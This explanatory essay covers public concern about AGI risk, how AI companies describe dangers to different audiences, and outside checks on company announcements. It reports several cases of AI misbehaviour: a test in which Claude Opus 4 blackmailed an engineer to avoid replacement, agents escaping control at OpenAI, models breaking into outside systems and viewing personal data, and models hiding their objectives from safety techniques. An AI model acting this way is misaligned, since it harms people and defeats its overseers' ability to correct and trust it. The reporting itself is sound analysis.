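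Public pressure can also produce bad rules. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, German voters feared nuclear accidents more than the familiar danger of air pollution, and the government, facing large protests, decided to close the country's nuclear power stations. Coal and gas replaced much of the electricity, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

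The same could happen with AI, and data centres are an early example. A county that turns one away may just push it to the next county, without making any model safer. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic worries. He rejects the idea, popular in the industry, that AI has a marketing problem, and calls public concern "democratic accountability working as it should". But he also fears that it could become "formless anger and violence". He heads an AI company that has its own bill to promote, so he has an interest in how that concern is directed, but the German example suggests he is right to worry.

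Voters can give legislators a reason to act, but they can't be expected to design a testing regime. Whether pressure for "something to be done about AI" leads to good policy will therefore depend on the proposals available when legislators respond.

### Preparing for an accident

Suppose an AI agent with a badly specified goal cuts off electricity to a large city for three days. If Ruth still has her angry chatbot in mind, she may want the government to ban chatbots with personalities, which wouldn't address the cause. If she already understands misalignment, she is more likely to ask who gave the agent control of the grid and who had tested it. Early attention might make the response to an accident steadier. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, because no such disaster has happened and nobody can compare how informed and uninformed publics would respond.

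The opposing view is that public opinion on such matters changes only in response to dramatic events, so early campaigns are mostly wasted. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, drew a comparison with COVID-19 in a 2023 essay. In February 2020 most Americans were living normally, and by early April most were under orders to stay at home. Years of warnings from epidemiologists had not produced a comparable change.

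Events may not shift public opinion so reliably for AI. Quinnipiac's poll figures on whether AI does more harm than good barely moved after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, although legislators did respond. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI", where METR's president testified about the break-in (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

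An event also can't change minds until people hear about it, so a law on reporting incidents is more useful if it exists before the incident. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, that the company gave only a partial account at the end of July, and that the public learned in August that things were much worse than the company had implied.

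Even if dramatic events change opinion, preparation affects what happens next. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was struggling in Congress until the anger over thalidomide. Because the bill already existed, Congress was able to pass the 1962 drug law within months. South Korea was similarly quick to test for COVID-19 because it had changed its rules on emergency approval of tests after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. The South Korean example supports both sides, since the country made that change in response to an earlier dramatic event.

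In both cases, it was enough for a few legislators and officials to have prepared in advance, without the whole population paying attention. So this argument gives ordinary people the weakest reason of the four to pay attention now, although legislators may not prepare unless some voters show an interest.

### How AI safety groups turned to the public

For years, most people who worried about AGI tried to persuade AI researchers and officials first. The Future of Life Institute kept journalists out of its January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico so that the leading researchers there could talk freely. This caution was reasonable, because researchers were tired of newspaper pictures of the Terminator, and public excitement about powerful AI might have attracted more people to build it.

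ChatGPT made AI a public subject anyway. In an open letter in March 2023, the same institute asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It argued that society should not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", which is close to the argument from consent. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no major company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no specific request, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

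Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the danger since the early 2000s, refused to sign the March letter because it asked for too little. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which for most of the 2010s did mathematical research on how to make AGI safe. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. That May it said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The change follows fairly directly from MIRI's pessimism, because if technical work can't succeed in time, the remaining hope is to gain more time, which only governments can do.

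Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to general readers in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what goals a superintelligence would end up with, and that it would probably kill everyone while pursuing them. They call for an international ban. The book became a bestseller, and according to their anniversary post its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026, but none of this attention shows how many readers changed their minds.

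In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed it. Unlike the earlier letter, which had asked companies for a six-month pause, this statement would give the public a say in whether the ban ended, though it didn't explain how to measure buy-in.

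Several people who also took AI risk seriously thought these campaigns were a mistake. Nora Belrose, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire. Safety researchers learn a lot from working on the newest models, she wrote, and development might move to countries with weaker rules, or leap forward when the pause ended. Others objected to the book's certainty. The book claims that humanity gets only one try. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, complained in her review that this claim depends on AI improving very suddenly, which the book does little to defend. If progress is more gradual, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems, and a worldwide ban looks less necessary.

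Safety advocates also disagreed about tactics. A group that calls for a company to be shut down will find it harder to advise that company on safety, and a safety researcher who works there may think she can do more good from the inside. MIRI placed little value on that kind of influence because it didn't expect inside work to succeed. So the disagreement was much more about how likely disaster is and what would prevent it than about whether the public deserved to know.

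### What caring would ask of a citizen

People can care about AGI risk without joining MIRI's campaign, going on a march, giving up ChatGPT or estimating the chance of extinction themselves. In *AI Warnings Demand Public Control*, Teige (2026) considers how ordinary people can judge competing claims about AI, and argues that governments should require safeguards without waiting for certainty about when or how a catastrophe might happen. Ruth needn't wait for certainty either. She can't settle the dispute between Hinton and Andrew Ng, but she can recognize that it is unsettled and ask what her government is doing in the meantime.

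It would help if she understood one way the harm could happen well enough to explain it to her son. Before an election, she could ask the candidates whether an independent body should be able to block the release of an unsafe model, and who would run it. "What will you do about AI?" is a worse question because a candidate can answer it with almost anything. After an incident, she could try to find out who investigated it and what the company withheld. If a bill comes up, she could write to her representative about a particular clause.

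She might do it and conclude that a ban is a bad idea, or that she would rather have the new medicines sooner. That would still count as attention in the sense these arguments require. Journalists, civil servants, union officials and others whose work gives them more influence have reason to spend more time on it than she does.

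## How do AI companies describe their work and its dangers to different audiences?

Most of what the public can find out about the newest AI systems comes, directly or through journalists, from the companies that build them. What the companies say depends on the audience. Television viewers see tools that help people plan a house move or write software, while prospective buyers of Anthropic shares read that advanced AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The companies also write essays for the general public, advise lawmakers and publish technical reports for specialists, and they describe the danger differently in each.

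### What executives have told the public since 2018

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when few people outside the field had heard of the company. In it, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit. It worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first and to start helping it. OpenAI did not ask ordinary readers to do anything, and said it had to be at the cutting edge itself because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough.

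In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, but published only a small version. It promised better writing assistants and translation, but warned that people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam. It also asked other researchers to discuss when they should withhold their work. Newspapers shortened this to an AI "too dangerous to release". OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was modest compared with later ones about human survival.

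In February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He promised abundance, a faster-growing economy and new scientific knowledge, but also wrote that OpenAI would act as if the risks were "existential". He called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important project in human history. He also defended iterative deployment and asked for a worldwide conversation about how to govern AGI and share its benefits.

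Within a year, Altman sounded calmer. At Davos in January 2024 he said AGI would change the world "much less than we all think". That December he predicted that it would arrive sooner than most people expected and matter much less. In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because people define it so differently. He had given a reasonable explanation for this view in the December interview, saying that a long stretch would separate AGI from superintelligence and that many of the safety concerns belonged to the later stage. But anyone who followed only what he said about "AGI" would have heard it go from the most important project in history to something fairly unimportant in under two years.

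Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, has the same calm tone. He wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had started, and predicted that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s, while people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He named two main dangers, misaligned AI and superintelligence in too few hands, but didn't mention extinction. He also said whole classes of jobs would disappear, and asked society to start discussing the broad limits on how people use AI.

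Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence*, published seven weeks later, is a few hundred words long. He promised everyone a superintelligence of their own to help them reach their goals, probably in glasses of the kind Meta sells. He gave "novel safety concerns" a couple of sentences and spent more of the essay on a rival vision, in which companies automate all valuable work and people live on handouts. He didn't ask readers to do anything in particular.

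Dario Amodei moved in the opposite direction, from hope to warning. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he explained why Anthropic usually talked about risks. He thought that market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks, and that a company praising its own technology can sound like a propagandist. He then mostly set the dangers aside and described the benefits at length, because he thought fear alone would not be enough and wanted readers to have something to hope for. He expected AI to do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments, and thought that biology's most important discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. He invited specialists to improve on his guesses.

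Fifteen months later, Amodei set out the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in about 2027. They might turn on everyone else, help a terrorist kill millions or help a dictator seize power. Even if they did none of these things, they could put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change could be destabilizing. Amodei still thought "our odds are good" and promised a "hugely better world" once the dangers were overcome. He wanted to "jolt people awake" and asked for transparency laws as a first step. He also wanted rich people to give away more of their money.

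In his essay of about 20,000 words, Amodei explicitly rejected the idea that disaster is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. It is unclear how much of this reached the public. Anthropic gave the essay to journalists before publication, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced it as a warning of civilization-level damage unless people intervene quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the remedies were more worth reading than the warnings.

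### A large benefit, a grave danger and a careful company

In most of these texts, the executive promises an enormous benefit, warns of a serious danger, and presents the company as a careful one that has to stay near the front of the field. Altman combined the promise and the warning in 2023, when he argued that the benefits of AGI were so great that stopping it forever was neither possible nor desirable, so society and the developers had to get it right. Zuckerberg is unusual in presenting what his competitors want to build as the main danger.

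The companies defend their work by arguing that AGI is coming whatever any one of them does. Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. On this view, a careful company at the front can at least study the most capable models, show that safety measures are practical and press for laws that bind its less careful rivals. Amodei also points to sacrifices Anthropic makes. Its system cards often run to hundreds of pages, and the people who write them could have spent that time making money for the company.

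Quartz objected that the essay "reads as a positioning statement", in which a man helping to lead a gold rush presents his company as the only one worrying publicly. That is a fair description, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. A more serious objection is that the argument treats rivals' behavior as fixed, which makes continuing look like the only choice.

Suppose five companies are all within three months of building AGI. If one stops, AGI is delayed by at most three months, so each can reasonably say that stopping alone would achieve little. But if all five stopped, the delay could be much longer. The case for continuing therefore depends on whether they could agree to stop, and on what companies in other countries would do if they stopped.

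Amodei argues that stopping or substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable", but he holds this claim to a lower standard of evidence than he applies elsewhere. He criticizes people who expect AI to seek power for relying on "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives", yet his own argument is also largely about incentives. Nobody has seriously tried to negotiate an agreement to stop or slow AI. An attempt might fail, and getting China to agree would be difficult. Amodei knows more about AI than most of his critics do, but he has no such advantage in predicting whether countries would agree to a treaty.

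He does leave some room for slowing AI. He proposes denying authoritarian countries advanced chips, so that the democracies gain a lead and can spend some of it building AI more carefully. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for the whole industry to pace itself. Readers of the January essay could easily have concluded that industry-wide pacing was not worth discussing.

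In its charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. It gave as an example condition a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether a rival was careful enough, and it has never acted on the commitment.

### What customers see

On 8 February 2026, thirteen days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic advertised to more than 100 million Americans during the Super Bowl. Its campaign warned that adverts were coming to AI, but not to its own chatbot, Claude. In one commercial, a man asks for advice about talking to his mother, and the chatbot, played by an actor, ends up promoting a dating site for people who want to meet older women. OpenAI had recently announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT. Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest", because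 OpenAI had promised to keep adverts separate from ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI used a commercial to promote Codex, its tool for writing software, telling viewers that people can just build things. Google showed a mother and her young son using Gemini to picture their new home, and Meta advertised smart glasses for athletes. Amazon came closest to mentioning AGI risk, with a comic commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth is convinced that the company's assistant, Alexa+, is trying to kill him.

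It would be odd for AI companies to advertise their products by talking about extinction. However, television adverts for prescription drugs in the United States have to state the drug's main risks, and no such rule covers adverts for chatbots.

The comparison with drugs is limited because nobody seriously expects today's Claude to wipe out humanity. In September Anthropic's Evan Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. An advert for Claude that doesn't mention extinction therefore leaves out the development of more powerful models, which the customer's money helps to pay for, rather than a side effect of Claude itself.

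Launch announcements can promote a model without mentioning its risks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it called the model the world's best for coding. The system card it published the same day described a test in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model tried to blackmail him, even though the researchers had told it that its replacement shared its values. They had deliberately left the model few other options, so the figure doesn't show how often it would blackmail real people. The result might still have mattered to a customer deciding whether to let the model read company email.

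### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue if it leaves out an important risk, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. Before Anthropic filed, people wondered how its prospectus would describe the risk that AI could end the world. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered a mock risk factor saying there was no guarantee that the products would not "precipitate the collapse of civilization". The State of AI, a small news site, predicted that lawyers would describe the risk of extinction as a set of regulatory, reputational and liability risks.

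Anthropic described both the dangers and the benefits of AI in its SEC filing of 26 October 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central sentence, which begins "Concerns have been raised". The filing attributes those concerns to people inside Anthropic as well as outside researchers, regulators and others. They fear that sufficiently advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose existential risks, particularly if people misuse it or let it act with little oversight. Anthropic also wrote that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach and transform the economy more than electricity did.

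Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice ("concerns have been raised"). Investors can tell from this wording that some people at Anthropic are worried, but not how many, or whether the company agrees with them. Hubinger had been much plainer, telling the public that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, a level of concern that the filing's wording does not convey.

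The more specific warnings are often more informative. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If such a model were misaligned, it could weaken the training of its successors. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

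In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. One found a password, gained administrator access and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Journalists emphasized the length of these warnings. By Mills' count, the risk factors contain 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as in Meta's IPO filing. But length is a poor measure of danger or candour, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and quantum computers are not expected to end civilization. A slightly better comparison comes from *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on a draft, carried by The Straits Times.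 Risk factors took up about 31% of the main text, compared with 14% in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

These dangers concern investors because of their financial consequences. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described rogue AI as less a science-fiction problem than an "operational risk", which could lead to lawsuits, higher security costs and a loss of customers' trust. According to Gizmodo, CNBC reported before the filing that it would also list public hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk. This is a sensible way to advise someone about a share price, but it barely addresses the risk of extinction.

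Investors also had access to news that the general public could easily have missed, since few people read amendments to securities filings. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to add that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This means that AI might soon be speeding up AI research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

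On a 2023 web page about its structure, OpenAI advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". In their annual reports in early 2025, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta gave the more conventional warning that AI could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations.

### What lawmakers and specialists read

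Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI could "go quite wrong", and proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. By then, Chinese models had become much more competitive and Congress had become less interested in regulation. But models had also become more capable, so lawmakers might reasonably have asked why he no longer saw a case for requiring approval.

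In comments on the White House's AI plan in March 2025, Google complained that policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". About three weeks later its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a 145-page paper for specialists, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper gave "existential risks that permanently destroy humanity" as a clear example of the severe harm the laboratory wanted to prevent. In a blog post for general readers, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the laboratory said more gently that even a small possibility of harm deserved serious attention.

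Anthropic (2026) asked for stricter rules in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "significant death, injury, or damage", and recommended following the definition in California's SB 53. That law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The threshold is far below extinction because legislators need a standard that courts can apply, and no court could enforce a rule that applied only after extinction.

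Zuckerberg told a closed Senate forum in September 2023 that safety and access were the two defining issues for AI. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published for specialists in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It did not cover loss of control, although Zuckerberg announced a few months later that superintelligence was in sight.

Companies give specialists the most detail. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI explained that it was treating the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic has published a risk report of more than 100 pages on whether its systems pose catastrophic risk, though one of the appendices is redacted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's set of voluntary safety rules, says that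 such reports leave out sensitive details about training and business partners, and that Anthropic aims to have outsiders review the reports.

### Where the accounts differ

The table gives one document for each company and audience, with the main danger it names.

| Audience | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Super Bowl adverts, February 2026: adverts in chatbots | Codex advert, February 2026: none | Gemini advert, February 2026: none | Smart glasses adverts, February 2026: none |
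| General public | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026: rogue AI, mass killing, tyranny, unemployment | *The Gentle Singularity*, June 2025: misalignment, concentrated power | *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, April 2025: misuse, misalignment | *Personal Superintelligence*, July 2025: "novel safety concerns" |
| Investors | Anthropic, Form S-1, October 2026: existential risk, liability, lost trust | Web page on its structure, June 2023: losing the investment | Alphabet annual report, February 2025: legal trouble, damaged brands | Annual report, January 2025: harmful content, legal trouble |
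| Lawmakers | Anthropic, *Advanced AI Framework*, June 2026: significant death, injury or damage | Altman's Senate testimony, May 2025: losing America's lead | Comments on the White House AI plan, March 2025: misguided regulation | Zuckerberg's Senate remarks, September 2023: unsafe AI, unequal access |
| Specialists | Claude Opus 4 system card, May 2025: blackmail in tests, help with weapons | GPT-5 system card, August 2025: help with biological weapons | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, April 2025: severe harm, up to extinction | *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |

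The documents span three years, so some of the differences exist because people changed their minds or the political climate changed. A single document also can't cover everything a company tells an audience. Amodei, for example, has discussed extinction in many interviews, and Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

Many differences in how companies describe their work to different audiences are harmless. A drug company gives patients a leaflet, doctors prescribing information, and shareholders an annual report. Nobody calls this deceitful, because a regulator has approved the leaflet and all three documents describe the same drug. AI companies' accounts of their work are harder to reconcile. A legislator who read only Google's comments in March 2025 would have thought that policymakers worried too much about AI. The next month, researchers could read in a Google DeepMind paper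 that the company was working out how to prevent severe harm to humanity. Neither audience got the whole argument, though the two accounts could both be true if Google thinks it can manage the danger without much new law.

Anthropic's accounts differ most on whether it can slow down. Amodei told the public in January that commercial competition would make it increasingly hard to focus on the danger of rogue AI, and that only legislation could solve this. In its draft prospectus, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors that new models drive revenue and that a company has to release them continuously, one overlapping with the next, to stay among the leaders. It also told them that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, although it believed the market would reward reliable AI. Mowshowitz takes the version filed in October to mean that Anthropic won't pace itself unless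 the rest of the industry does too, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. On his reading, the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, which is the process that worries Hubinger most.

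## How well do the companies' announcements stand up to outside checks?

Comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells lawmakers can show that its accounts differ, but someone outside the company has to check which is closer to the truth. In 2026 outsiders looked closely at five announcements, two by OpenAI about mathematics and three by Anthropic about hacking, biology and the speed of its own research. Each time, at least part of the main result held up, but the outsiders also found something wrong, missing or open to dispute. They could check most when the company had published the result itself, and least when the evidence stayed in its private records.

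### Mathematics, where the evidence is public

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that its unreleased model had produced. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

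As Constantin reported in *OpenAI maths release* (2026), OpenAI had warned that results without a formal version could have problems, and it promised to fix them quickly and keep every earlier version public. A formal version is a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In November the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, said about 45% of the manuscripts had Lean code. That leaves roughly 400 for people to check, and one mathematician doubted that anyone had checked all the results properly.

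OpenAI withdrew three of the 722, or 0.4%, within a day, but nobody can read 400 research papers that quickly. If each paper took a specialist a week, reading them all would take one person almost eight years. More errors may therefore turn up among the manuscripts that no computer has checked.

OpenAI disclosed how many problems it gave the model, which shows that the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of them. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Outsiders can check the proofs without the model, but they can't check that statement. A week before the release, a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI asked AI companies to stop testing private models on hard problems and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI gave an average computing cost, but it still used a private model.

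On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had relied on it for decades without such a proof. A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof in November. The proof settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which has carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute since 2000. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

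The committee did criticize OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work on which the proof rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). A computer check would not catch this, because it tests only whether each step follows from the previous ones. The omission doesn't weaken the proof, but it matters to anyone using the proof to judge how close AI is to doing research by itself, because finishing what people started, though impressive, requires less of an AI system than starting from nothing.

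### Did Mythos make a leap in hacking?

On 7 April Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a large increase in its ability to hack. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that uses the model to secure important software. Quartz (2026) reports that the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and said that only the most skilled human security researchers were better than the model at finding and exploiting flaws.

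Most outsiders couldn't test this because they couldn't use the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted one sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped" and complained that nobody could tell what role people had played in the results. The British government's AI Security Institute did have access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up from earlier models, which were already improving fast. But the institute couldn't determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn of the news site Digit emphasised.

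The fullest review came in June, with Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pointed out that Anthropic had claimed a leap in two different skills: finding flaws in software, and exploiting a known flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests, which mostly measure exploitation, into one index. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they were looking at scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos. Epoch AI collected the scores from several places, including public leaderboards, the British testers and Anthropic, rather than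 running the tests itself, so its review was only partly independent of Anthropic. Still, the jump showed up on several tests that Anthropic hadn't designed.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, so the number could have risen even if the new tools were no better at finding flaws than the old ones.

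Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was one useful test case. Its maintainers had reportedly already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

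Anthropic was therefore right about exploiting flaws but may have exaggerated the improvement in finding them. To find out whether it did, someone would have to give Mythos and an older model the same code and the same budget.

### Who found the enzyme system?

On 23 September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Part of it resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "autonomously", with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

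Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how the agents gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of a kind that writes DNA from an RNA template, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. In one of these systems, an already known enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. In laboratory work, people then found that the repeats are copied into short RNA molecules when a virus infects a bacterium. This suggests that the repeats have a function, but nobody knows what it is, and nothing shows that the system can edit genes. Anthropic was open about this from the start, since Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) appeared on the day of the announcement.

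The dispute is about credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that Claude's discovery was "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, says that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately copying him, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" implied.

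Anthropic had told the New York Times in September that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them. If true, this answers the suspicion of copying, but outsiders can't verify it. It also doesn't address Mestre's point about human guidance. Anthropic says its staff only wrote the first prompt and did the later laboratory work. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein noted that four of the six authors on Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

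If Mestre is right, the pattern itself is more certain, because two separate efforts found it. But Anthropic's belief that Claude noticed it first would be wrong, and its account of how independently Claude worked might also be wrong. To judge that account, an outsider would need to see the prompt, the full search records and Mestre's drafts. Some readers never heard about the dispute. Two days after the New York Times published its doubts, Smithsonian magazine's summary of Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) said that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own".

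### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

In its August risk report, Anthropic assessed whether its systems could cause a catastrophe. It said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of 2 would mean doing in six months the research that used to take a year.

METR also read a private version of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. At that rate, what used to be a year's progress takes only about three days longer than at a factor of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative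 than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

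METR had also objected to an earlier report. In May, it wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026).

METR also published its own estimate on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time workers at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Most of the workers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

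The main calculation used a combined benchmark score and gave a factor of 1.9. Other choices of method gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR's figure is therefore too uncertain to disprove Anthropic's "not yet". It is better evidence that the public wording left out a possibility the company took seriously in private.

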